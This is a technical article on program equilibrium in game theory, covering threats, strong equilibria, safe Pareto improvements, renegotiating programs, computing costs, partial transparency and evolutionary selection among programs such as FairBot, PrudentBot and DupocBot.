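In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is already the harshest punishment, so the uncertainty restricts which agreements are possible instead. In the lopsided deal, player 2 cooperates with a defector, their worst outcome, 60% of the time. If that outcome is bad enough, player 2 would rather have mutual defection. A robust agreement can therefore never involve one player exploiting the other, which leaves only mutual cooperation, mutual defection and mixtures of the two. This rules out the lopsided deal, with payoffs (3.6, 1.2), which passes the punishment test.

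Conitzer warns that misjudging whether a punishment is sufficient can trigger very damaging punishments that nobody meant to use, and he doesn't claim that harsher threats are better overall. For example, suppose that a successful demand is worth 3 to player 2 with probability 90% and 6 with probability 10%. Suppose also that, with probability d, player 2 submits a program that always demands, regardless of what player 1 does. Fighting with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3 deters the player 2 who values a successful demand at 6, which raises player 1's payoff by 4/3 in a tenth of the remaining cases. But it lowers player 1's payoff by 1/3 against the program that always demands. The harsher threat is therefore better if (1 − d) × 0.1 × 4/3 > d/3, which means d < 2/7.

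### Judging the player at submission or at execution

All this assumes that something is wrong with threats that would hurt the threatener if carried out. One could reply that players submit programs precisely to commit themselves to actions they wouldn't choose later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the inability to make credible threats or promises as an important cause of failed cooperation. It gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, which solves the dilemma.

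Keeping that promise also lowers the committed player's payoff, because once the other player has cooperated, the committed player earns 3 by cooperating and would earn 4 by defecting. Anyone who objects to fighting because it isn't the best action at the time should object to keeping the promise too. The output test rejects both the threat and the promise, and plain Nash equilibrium accepts both, so each is consistent. The punishment test accepts the promise and rejects the threat, so anyone who uses it has to explain why a player can commit to one and not the other.

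This would make sense in some settings. For example, a contract might bind the parties while they all comply and release them if one breaks it. A program that keeps the agreement and hands the decision back to its owner after a deviation works the same way. But the standard program game has no such release, and player 1 is better off without one.

If one judges rationality when a player submits a program, the harm a threat would do to that player matters only in proportion to the chance of having to carry it out, which is zero in equilibrium. Van Damme's survey supports judging rationality later, when the threat must be carried out, on the grounds that it is irrational to expect a rational player to do something irrational. But the survey is about games with no outside mechanism for enforcing commitments, and program games have one.

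Salcedo makes the same distinction. He excludes program equilibrium from his analysis because it commits a player between deciding on an action and performing it. His own concept is for settings where choices are instantaneous and players can hide their intentions. On this view, a rule against self-defeating threats applies to a different situation, in which players can't bind themselves, and is not a correction to program equilibrium.

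As with subgame perfection, judging whether a program's actions are rational when it runs is more reasonable if the program calculates expected payoffs at that point, or if its owner can intervene. But this leaves the question of why player 1 would submit such a program when a program that fights automatically would earn more. Perhaps the programming language can't express a binding threat, or the opponent can't verify one.

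If binding threats are possible, player 2 has the same reason to be bound to demanding, which leads back to the commitment race.

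## Can equilibria that are bad for both players be ruled out?

Some equilibria are bad for both players. In the demand game, (1.2, 1.2) is an equilibrium payoff although both players could get 2. If player 1 is bound to fight and player 2 is bound to demand, both get 0, but this isn't an equilibrium because either player would gain by giving way.

### Deviating together

Nash equilibrium allows (1.2, 1.2) because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a strong equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. A group can consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

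With two players, the only joint deviations are by both players, who can together reach any feasible payoffs by submitting the right programs. A program equilibrium is therefore strong if no feasible payoffs are better for both players. Requiring equilibria to be strong rules out (1.2, 1.2) in the demand game, because both players would gain by switching together to the matching program for (2, 2). In the demand game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requirement keeps exactly the equilibria with payoffs on the Pareto frontier, including the one with unequal payoffs (3.6, 1.2).

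The usual objection to considering joint deviations is that the players who deviate might then cheat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without programs, no strong equilibrium exists, because both players would gain by moving together from mutual defection to cooperation, even though each would then gain by defecting. This objection is weaker when players submit programs. Any payoffs that are better for both players than those of an equilibrium are individually rational, so by the folk theorem the players can write matching programs that enforce them.

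With three players, the test can also rule out good outcomes. When the three pirates divide their gold, pirates 1 and 2 can defect together and get 14 each whatever pirate 3 does, because a single lawyer has no effect. The even split of 10 each is therefore not a strong equilibrium. Three programs that always defect do form a strong equilibrium, because pirates 1 and 2 get 14, the most anyone can get, and pirate 3 gets nothing and can't change this alone. The total is then 28, compared with 30 under the even split.

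In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study outcomes that are stable against deviations by groups when a mediator can play for anyone who lets it. One of their theorems implies that if players with equally large jobs choose among machines, a mediator can support the assignment with the lowest average delay, however the machines slow down under load. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find a natural class of mediators for routing problems that can support fair and efficient outcomes against every group. They use a stricter test, in which a group may also deviate if one member gains and no member loses. A mediator couldn't sustain the pirates' even split, though, because pirates 1 and 2 could decline its help and defect.

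If the mediator's advice depends on chance, a group could wait to hear some of the advice before deciding whether to deviate. Heller's *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* shows that if no group would deviate before hearing any advice, none would do so at a later stage.

### Demands that collide

Two players have to talk in order to deviate together. *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studies coordination games in which players talk first and each privately knows how much they like each outcome. In equilibria that the players would not want to renegotiate, they always coordinate, and they choose the outcome both prefer whenever there is one. But this result assumes equilibrium, in which each player correctly predicts how the other will act.

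Players who only have beliefs about each other's programs can get this wrong. Suppose each player in the demand game thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give way only to one particular tough program. Player 1 believes this program is one that yields only if it can prove that player 2 shares, and player 2 believes it is AlwaysDemand. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is equally tough, in which case both get 0.

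Being tough gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 from always yielding. It gives player 2 an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 2 from always sharing. Both therefore submit their tough programs and get 0.

This is a subjective equilibrium, because each program is a best reply to its owner's beliefs. Strong equilibrium can't rule it out, because that refinement applies only to combinations of programs that are Nash equilibria. But subjective equilibrium is too permissive to give useful predictions, because players could do almost anything given suitable beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore look for a change to a program that its owner would accept under any beliefs in a broad class.

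### Improvements that don't depend on a prediction

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players act that never makes anyone worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes makes someone better off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who let representatives play for them. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

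An ordinary agreement is harder to reach because the players may disagree about what would happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe two drivers in Chicken who could toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will accept the coin toss. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) has a similar example where someone decides whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken.

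One can sometimes avoid this question by changing the game in a way that gives the players no reason to play differently. This approach assumes that players never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that earns less than some other action whatever the other players do. It also assumes that they treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. These assumptions link outcomes of the old game to outcomes of the new one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses such links to define a safe Pareto improvement. The new game is one if every outcome of the old game is linked only to outcomes that are at least as good for everyone, and at least one possible outcome becomes better for someone.

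Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 has a third action, Concede, which always gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would always do better by swerving, so never concedes. Before they play, the players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and that the two words will determine their actions and a payment.

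| Words written | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 "dare", player 2 "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Player 1 "swerve", player 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
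| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same. If player 2 dares with probability d, player 1 earns 5 − 14d by daring in ordinary Chicken and 3 − 2d by swerving, so daring is better if d is below 1/6. Under the agreement, daring earns 5 − 7d and swerving earns 4 − d, so the threshold is still 1/6. The agreement makes a crash less harmful without making either player more inclined to risk one.

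This method often fails when players want different deals. If an outcome is on the Pareto frontier, neither player's payoff from it can rise without the other's falling, so the rescaling has to leave it unchanged. If there are two such outcomes, the rescaling has to leave two of each player's payoffs unchanged, and a linear rescaling that does this changes nothing. In the meeting game with three slots, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both on the frontier, so a missed meeting must still give both players 0.

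The same problem arises in the demand game if the players choose between tough and lenient programs, because the deals (2, 2) and (1, 3) are both on the frontier. Payments between the players don't help in either game, because both deals already have the highest possible total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the outcome. They show that this makes a safe Pareto improvement possible in almost every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

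### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't require the incentives to stay the same. Their programs replace a bad outcome with a better one and leave the good deals alone. Each player starts with a default program, which can be any program they might have submitted anyway, and adds a renegotiation step:

1. Check whether the other program also consists of a default program and a renegotiation step. If it doesn't, run the default program against it.
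2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' renegotiation rules to that outcome. A rule replaces an outcome with one that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both rules choose the same replacement, play this player's part of it. If they don't, play what the default program would have played in step 2.

Renegotiation therefore changes the outcome only if both programs contain the step and their rules agree. In the meeting game, both rules could replace every missed meeting with a meeting in slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0. If player 1 submits "always slot 1" with this step and player 2 submits "always slot 2" with it, they meet in slot 3.

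DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, even though it might seem to weaken their bargaining position, if the player is certain that nobody will punish it. No punishment means that when the two programs don't renegotiate, each responds to the other as it would to the other's default program. If the other program has no renegotiation step, or if the two programs' renegotiation rules disagree, the outcome is the same as without renegotiation. If the rules agree, the outcome is at least as good for both players. Under this condition, a player who adds the step whenever they lose nothing by it will always add it.

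But the players' rules may well disagree. In the demand game, player 1 might want to replace a fight with (2, 2) and player 2 with (1, 3), in which case the programs would still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements. The players have to agree on an improvement, much as they first had to agree on a deal.

### A floor for both players

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the selection problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands. Both programs must use the same selection rule, but the players have no reason to bargain over which one, because a player who wants a different result can get it by changing their program's set instead.

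In the demand game, player 1 might accept any improvement on a fight as long as player 2 gets at most 2, and player 2 might accept any improvement as long as player 1 gets at most 1. Each player's set includes that player's favourite deal, which is (2, 2) for player 1 and (1, 3) for player 2. The sets still overlap, and the best point in the overlap is (1, 2).

This point is what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. Formally, player i's payoff at this point is

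min over all Pareto-efficient action profiles a of uᵢ(a).

The efficient outcomes of the demand game run from (2, 2) to (1, 3). Player 1's lowest payoff among them is 1 and player 2's is 2, which confirms (1, 2). The players reach (1, 2) if player 1 yields with probability 3/4 and player 2 shares with probability 1/3. Player 1 then expects 3/4 × (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1) = 1, and player 2 expects 3/4 × (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3) = 2.

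To guarantee this floor, each player adds a particular set of outcomes to those they already accept. Take the outcome that the programs would otherwise reach. Player 1 adds every outcome that

- gives player 2 exactly what they would otherwise get, or 2 if that is higher, and
- gives player 1 at least what they would otherwise get, and at least 1.

The set that player 1 adds is called player 1's projection of the original outcome. If the programs would otherwise fight, player 1's projection is the line from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and player 2's is the line from (1, 2) to (1, 3). The two lines meet only at (1, 2), so if both players add their projections and no other outcome is acceptable to both, they get (1, 2) instead of (0, 0).

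The additional outcomes that a program accepts have to depend on the other player's program. Suppose player 1's program would reach (0.8, 2.4) against one version of player 2's program and (2, 2) against another. Against the first version, player 1 would also like to accept (1.6, 2.4), which doubles player 1's payoff. But the second version might accept both (2, 2) and (1.6, 2.4). If player 1's program did too, the selection rule could choose (1.6, 2.4), and player 1 would lose 0.4. Player 1's program must therefore accept (1.6, 2.4) only against the first version.

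### The theorem and its assumptions

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the following. Take any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. If all players add their projections to their programs, the result is also a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. The proof uses these assumptions:

- The players know the base game and its payoffs, and all programs stop when they run against each other.
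- The programs can produce any mixture of the base game's outcomes, so a suitable replacement always exists.
- If the overlap grows only by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule had picked, the new pick is at least as good for everyone too.
- Each player is certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
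- Each player is certain that if they add their projection, the other program will at most add outcomes from the same projection to its own set. It won't remove any.

The theorem follows from comparing player 1's program with and without the projection. A program that never renegotiates acts like one whose set of acceptable outcomes is empty, so we can assume that player 2's program also has such a set.

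1. If player 2's program accepts nothing in player 1's projection, the overlap is the same as before, and so is the outcome.
2. If it does accept some of the projection and the programs had already reached an agreement, the overlap grows only by outcomes that are at least as good for both. By the assumption about the selection rule, neither player loses.
3. If there was no agreement before, the programs now choose an outcome from the projection, which is at least as good for both as the default.

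Therefore, neither player ever loses by adding the projection, whatever program they think the other might submit. When both add their projections, their sets share an outcome that gives each player at least the Pareto meet minimum.

The argument shows only that adding the projection is never worse, so one has to assume that players add outcomes when doing so doesn't hurt them. Otherwise player 1 might add only (2, 2) and player 2 only (1, 3), and they would still fight. If player 1 thinks there is any chance player 2's program would accept an outcome in player 1's projection and otherwise fight, adding the projection is strictly better.

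Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, found a similar floor for players who talk before an ordinary game. If they talk for long enough, each player gets at least as much in every equilibrium as in their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. In the meeting game, this floor is (1, 1). In the demand game without programs, it is (1, 3), because that is the only Nash equilibrium payoff. Applying the same rule to the program game gives a floor of (1, 2) again, because the efficient equilibria run from (2, 2) to (1, 3).

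In Rabin's negotiated equilibrium, the players know each other's strategies exactly, apart from any randomising. Rabin also considers players who may be wrong about each other, and according to DiGiovanni and colleagues, these players don't always get the Pareto meet minimum. One can still derive lower bounds on what they *expect* to get. Costa-Gomes adapts these bounds in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* to explain how people behave in experiments when they can exchange messages before playing. Programs do better than talk here because they can settle on a replacement after finding that the defaults clash.

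### What the floor leaves undecided

In the demand game, the payoffs that give each player at least the floor form a triangle with corners (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 3). This triangle has half the area of the triangle of Nash equilibrium payoffs. The players still have to bargain over the difference between (1, 2) and the frontier, which is worth 1 in total.

More rounds of renegotiation need not rule out equilibria that are bad for both players. Suppose the programs renegotiate ten times, and each round starts from the result of the previous one and must make both players better off. Player 1 might think that player 2 will eventually concede almost everything, but only if player 1 also makes tiny concessions along the way. Player 1 then raises player 2's payoff by 0.001 in each round. If player 2 reasons the same way, their payoffs end at about (1.01, 2.01). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that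 for any number of rounds, there are beliefs that fit their assumptions and leave the players as close to the floor as one likes.

The floor is also much less useful in games where some efficient outcome is terrible for one player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates against a defector gets 0, and this outcome is efficient because the defector gets 4, the highest possible payoff. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), which is worse for both players than mutual defection. If only individually rational efficient outcomes counted, the floor would be (1, 1), which still wouldn't rule out mutual defection by two DefectBots.

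Even in the demand game, the theorem doesn't rule out the equilibrium that gives both players 1.2. Suppose player 1 is sure that player 2 will submit the matching program for (1.2, 1.2). If player 1 adds a renegotiation step to the same program, the texts no longer match, and player 2's program punishes player 1 for being willing to renegotiate. Player 1's beliefs therefore violate the theorem's assumptions. Strong equilibrium rules out this outcome, but only by assuming that the players can change programs together.

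DiGiovanni and colleagues call punishing renegotiation implausible, because a renegotiating program treats an opponent that punishes renegotiation just as its default program would. This is a good reason not to write a program that singles out renegotiators, but a weaker reason not to write one that compares program texts, since that kind punishes every change, including harmless ones. Renegotiating programs also need to recognise each other by their structure, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when they can't. Two designers who write the renegotiation step differently might therefore still end up with a fight.

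### Does the prospect of renegotiation encourage threats?

A player who knows that a clash won't end in a fight has less reason to avoid a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that nobody risks a worse deal by accepting the Pareto meet minimum, however aggressively the players bargain. Player 2 gets at least 2 in every efficient deal, so player 2 gains nothing by forcing a clash that gives them 2 instead of accepting a deal. If player 1 also accepted replacements that gave player 2 more than 2, player 2 would have a reason to reject player 1's favourite deal, (2, 2).

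The floor is thus as high as it can be without making player 2 prefer a guaranteed clash to giving way. But it makes player 2 more willing to risk a clash. Let g be the probability that player 1 gives way to AlwaysDemand, and c be player 2's payoff if player 1 doesn't. Player 2 expects 3g + c(1 − g) from demanding and 2 from sharing.

| Player 2's payoff from a clash (c) | Demanding is better than sharing if player 1 gives way with probability |
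|---|---|
| 0 | above 2/3 |
| 1 | above 1/2 |
| 2 | above 0 |

Without renegotiation, player 2 needs to be fairly confident that player 1 will give way, and player 1 needs a chance above 1/2 that player 2 will give way. With the floor in place, any chance is enough for either player.

The theorem leaves out this effect because it compares each program with the same program plus a projection and keeps the players' beliefs fixed. This is reasonable for one player's choice, since the players submit their programs at the same time, so player 1 can't influence what player 2 submits. But if players generally expect each other to renegotiate, they will also expect tougher default programs. For the same reason, player 2 might write a program that accepts fewer outcomes when player 1 has added a projection, which would violate the theorem's last assumption. Player 1 could try to prevent this by adding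 the projection only if player 2's program doesn't become stricter in response, but the theorem only covers programs that always add it.

The agreement in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken doesn't have this side effect, because it improves the good outcomes along with the crash and keeps the incentives the same. Players in the demand game can't do this without outside money, so they have to weigh milder clashes against more frequent ones. Suppose that without renegotiation a share k of pairs would fight, for a total of 0, and the rest would reach a deal worth 4 in total. Suppose that with renegotiation everybody is tough and every pair ends at (1, 2), for a total of 3. Renegotiation then raises the average total only if 3 > 4(1 − k), so more than a quarter of the pairs would otherwise have to fight.

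## Which programs survive computing costs, imperfect observation and evolutionary selection?

The tests so far take the program game as given and discard some of its equilibria. One can also change the game. In the standard version, running a program doesn't reduce a player's payoff, programs read each other's code perfectly, and players can choose any program. Some equilibria rely on these assumptions.

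### Paying for computing time

Fortnow discounts payoffs for computing time by multiplying a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program runs and δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², the value he suggests, a payoff of 3 falls to 2.997 if the program runs for a billion steps. If a program never produces an action, its owner gets 0 and the opponent gets the highest payoff possible with the opponent's own action.

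This rules out little. For example, two copies of a matching program can enforce a lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3.6 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2. Player 2 gains only 0.2 over submitting DefectBot, but can't save time by leaving out the comparison of texts, because that would change the program's text and make player 1's program defect. Player 2 therefore does better by keeping the deal as long as 1.2 × δᵗ is more than 1, which allows about 180 billion steps.

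Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model. It applies if each player gets more in some outcome than the payoff to which the other can hold them. Equilibria can then approximate any feasible payoffs above these punishment payoffs, even if those payoffs require coordinated randomising. For any margin of error, some exact equilibrium has payoffs within that margin if δ is close enough to 1. The match isn't perfect because even the agreed programs take some time to run.

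Fortnow's model also has equilibria that Tennenholtz's lacks. Fortnow's programs can't toss coins, so players can randomise only when they choose a program. A punishing program can therefore run the deviating program to find its action, then choose the reply that is worst for the deviator. In a game where one player wins 1 by matching the other's choice and the other wins 1 by mismatching, a deviator gets 0 in Fortnow's model but 1/2 in Tennenholtz's. An agreement with payoffs of about 0.9 and 0.1 is therefore an equilibrium only in Fortnow's. If the deviating program tries to simulate the punishing program in return, it never stops and so also earns 0.

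The theorem fails when a player has nothing to lose. Fortnow gives this example:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 never gets more than 1 and can guarantee 1 by playing U. Without costs, program equilibria can give player 2 anything from 1 to 5. The payoffs (1, 3), for example, result if a coin toss decides between (U, L) and (D, R), or if player 2 plays R and player 1 plays U two thirds of the time. With costs, (1, 3) is out of reach, even approximately:

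1. Player 1 could submit a program that plays U immediately. It earns 1, less the smallest possible charge, and no punishment can lower this.
2. Player 1's equilibrium program must therefore be just as fast, so it can't read player 2's program. It plays U or D immediately.
3. If player 1 plays U with any probability, L is better for player 2 than R, because it earns 5 instead of 4 against U and the same against D. Player 2 therefore plays L.
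4. Player 1 then has to play U, because D would earn 0. The payoffs are about (1, 5).

The only other possibility is that player 1 always plays D and player 2 plays R, for payoffs of about (1, 1). Payoffs in between are ruled out because no player will accept even a tiny computing cost to check on an agreement that doesn't benefit them. The same reasoning rules out every point except (1, 3) on the edge of the demand game's triangle where player 1 gets exactly the minimax payoff of 1, but payoffs such as (1.01, 2) are still attainable.

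Computing costs can also create an equilibrium where there was none. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins $100, with a tie splitting the money, there is no Nash equilibrium, and no program equilibrium without computing costs. In Fortnow's model, it is an equilibrium for both players to submit a program that names 1 if the two programs' texts match, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than its output. Each player gets about $50.

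### Who pays for checking?

Computing costs, like trembling-hand perfection, favour programs that match text over programs that check behaviour. Two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium because a program that skips the comparison is no longer CliqueBot, so the other CliqueBot defects against it. Two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, because FairBot cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate, including those that do no checking. CooperateBot therefore earns the same 3 against FairBot without searching for a proof.

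Fortnow's discounting of payoffs for computation time would make DupocBot useless in practice. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰ texts of ten characters. If DupocBot has to search them all, δᵗ is practically zero for Fortnow's value of δ.

A milder charge leaves room for such programs. Suppose that a program costs its owner a small amount e for each level of proof in its code, however long the search takes. CooperateBot and DefectBot are free, FairBot costs e, and PrudentBot costs 2e because its second check relies on the consistency of arithmetic. If these four are the only programs, the best replies are:

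- DefectBot against DefectBot and against CooperateBot,
- CooperateBot against FairBot,
- FairBot against PrudentBot.

If players don't randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to submit DefectBot. This is only a conjecture for the case where players can submit any modal agent.

Cooperation returns if players randomise over programs. Suppose player 2 submits CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p. Player 1's expected payoffs are then:

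- 3(1 − p) from CooperateBot, which only PrudentBot exploits,
- 3 − e from FairBot,
- 3 + c − 2e from PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot.

These expected payoffs are equal if p = e/3 and c = e. With e = 0.03, for example, players submit FairBot 96% of the time, CooperateBot 3% and PrudentBot 1%. Each player's expected payoff is 2.97, the same as if both submitted FairBot. A player who submitted DefectBot would expect only 1.09.

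CooperateBot saves computation by relying on other programs to check for defectors. FairBot saves computation by leaving PrudentBot to deal with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot makes up for the computation its extra check requires by exploiting those cooperators.

This remains an equilibrium even if players can submit any modal agent. No program can choose better actions than PrudentBot against these three, so a program could only do better by using less computation. It would have to exploit CooperateBot and still reach mutual cooperation with FairBot using only one level of proof. That is impossible because at that level arithmetic can't prove that FairBot ever defects, so a program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

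For e below 1/3, the four programs have one other equilibrium. Players submit FairBot with probability e/2 and otherwise DefectBot, and everyone expects 1.

### Populations that cycle

An equilibrium in which players randomise can also describe a population in which each program has a certain share. One can then ask whether the population would reach these shares if successful programs spread. The standard model for this is replicator dynamics. If program i has share xᵢ, its share changes at the rate

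xᵢ × (program i's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

A program with an above-average payoff becomes more common, and a program whose share is zero stays at zero.

In this model, the cooperative mixture is unstable. The three programs beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Compared with the program around them, a few CooperateBots among FairBots gain e, a few PrudentBots among CooperateBots gain 1 − 2e, and a few FairBots among PrudentBots gain e. When the roles are reversed, FairBots lose e among CooperateBots, PrudentBots lose e among FairBots, and CooperateBots lose 3 − 2e among PrudentBots. In games of this form, a population spirals away from the mixture if the product of the three losses is larger than the product of the three gains. That is true here because 3 − 2e is more than 1 − 2e and the other gains and losses all equal e.

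In simulations with slightly different payoffs, the spiral leads to a large cycle. When e is small, almost all starting populations that contain all four programs enter this cycle and consist almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. CooperateBots slowly spread because they use less computation. Once CooperateBots are common enough, PrudentBots multiply by exploiting them, and FairBots then replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots shrink to a tiny share.

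Without PrudentBot, almost any starting population ends up as all DefectBots. CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot also have a cooperative mixture, in which a third of the population is FairBots and a share e is DefectBots, but the population spirals away from this one too. FairBots eventually fall below a share of about e/2, and then they meet each other too rarely to earn back their costs.

### Seeing only part of the other program

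Duclaux and colleagues replace perfect observation with what they call partial transparency. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief gives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. A fixed rule determines which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the true program, this is the standard program game. If every program produces the same belief, players might as well choose actions directly.

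They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the base game's Nash equilibria in definite actions. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that player 1's action in a program equilibrium isn't a best reply to player 2's action.
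2. Player 1 can submit a program that takes the best reply and looks the same to player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action.
4. Player 1 earns more, so the original programs weren't an equilibrium.

If player 2's program can only test player 1's program on a fixed list of inputs that doesn't include the real game, player 1 can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the real game. Cooperation then isn't an equilibrium, however long the list is.

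The theorem covers the case where programs can't detect anything. To see what happens in between, suppose that matching programs see the opponent's true text with probability m, and otherwise see the text they expect. (This is simpler than the model in the paper, and the calculations are new.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperative matching program gets 1 if the program sees the change and 4 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3m. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if m is at least 1/3. Other outcomes need different values:

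| Game | Payoffs | Lowest m that supports them |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3, 3) | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3.6, 1.2) | 5/6 |
| Demand game | (1, 3) | 0 |
| Demand game | (2, 2) | 1/3 |
| Demand game | (1.2, 1.2) | 4/5 |

As observation gets worse, the lopsided deal and the wasteful outcome disappear well before the equal splits do. In the lopsided deal, player 2 gains little by complying, so only near-certain punishment deters it from deviating. In the wasteful outcome, player 1 has to fight 40% of the time although yielding would be better, so enforcing this also requires accurate observation.

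This is one of the few tests that remove these outcomes without assuming that the players can change programs together. But it doesn't favour equal deals as such. If m is below 1/3, the most player 1 can get in the demand game is 1 + 3m. When m is 0.1, player 1's best remaining deal is (1.3, 2.7).

### Eight programs in competition

Duclaux and colleagues also test which equilibria evolution selects, first with full transparency. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator earns 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 0 and being exploited −1. These are the payoffs used here with 1 subtracted from each, so the incentives are the same. Computation is free. Four of the eight programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and the others run the opponent against simple test programs:

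- TitForTatBot does whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

The game has 21 extreme equilibria, meaning equilibria that aren't blends of others. They fall into three groups:

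| Programs in the mixtures | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. Let c, t and f be the probabilities of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. In equilibrium, no program can earn more than the cooperative payoff of 2 against this mix. DefectBot earns 3c, since only CooperateBot cooperates with it, so c is at most 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so t is at most 2f. Since t and f add up to at least 1/3, f must be at least 1/9.

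Duclaux and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and applied replicator dynamics. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them, and DupocBot survived alone in 8. DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

Mutual defection appears fragile in this setting. In a population of DefectBots, a DupocBot earns 0 against a DefectBot, as DefectBots do against each other, but it earns 2 against another DupocBot. Even a tiny share of DupocBots therefore grows, though very slowly at first. Once everyone cooperates, the three surviving programs earn the same, so selection favors none of them and CooperateBot persists, even though a population of only CooperateBots would be easy to exploit.

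### Does the result depend on the library?

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sets of programs. Removing CupodBot made no difference. They then added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except the exact text of DupocBot. Against this troll, DefectBot scores 3 and DupocBot scores 0. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%, but returned to 100% when they also added the proof-based CIMCIC and its mirror image. CIMCIC acts much like DupocBot, but its text is different, so the troll cooperates with it.

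The outcomes of DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot are also uncertain. Both programs cooperate with DupocBot because it defects against DefectBot. To prove that they cooperate, DupocBot would need a short proof that its own proof search against DefectBot fails, and whether a short enough proof exists is an open problem. The main results assume that none exists, so DupocBot defects against both programs. If one does exist, both pairs cooperate, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of the simulated populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

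Most of these variations add or remove only one or two programs. Duclaux and colleagues justify their small library by noting that adding strictly dominated programs wouldn't change the equilibria. But no modal agent is even weakly dominated when every opponent is allowed, so this doesn't justify leaving out all other programs.

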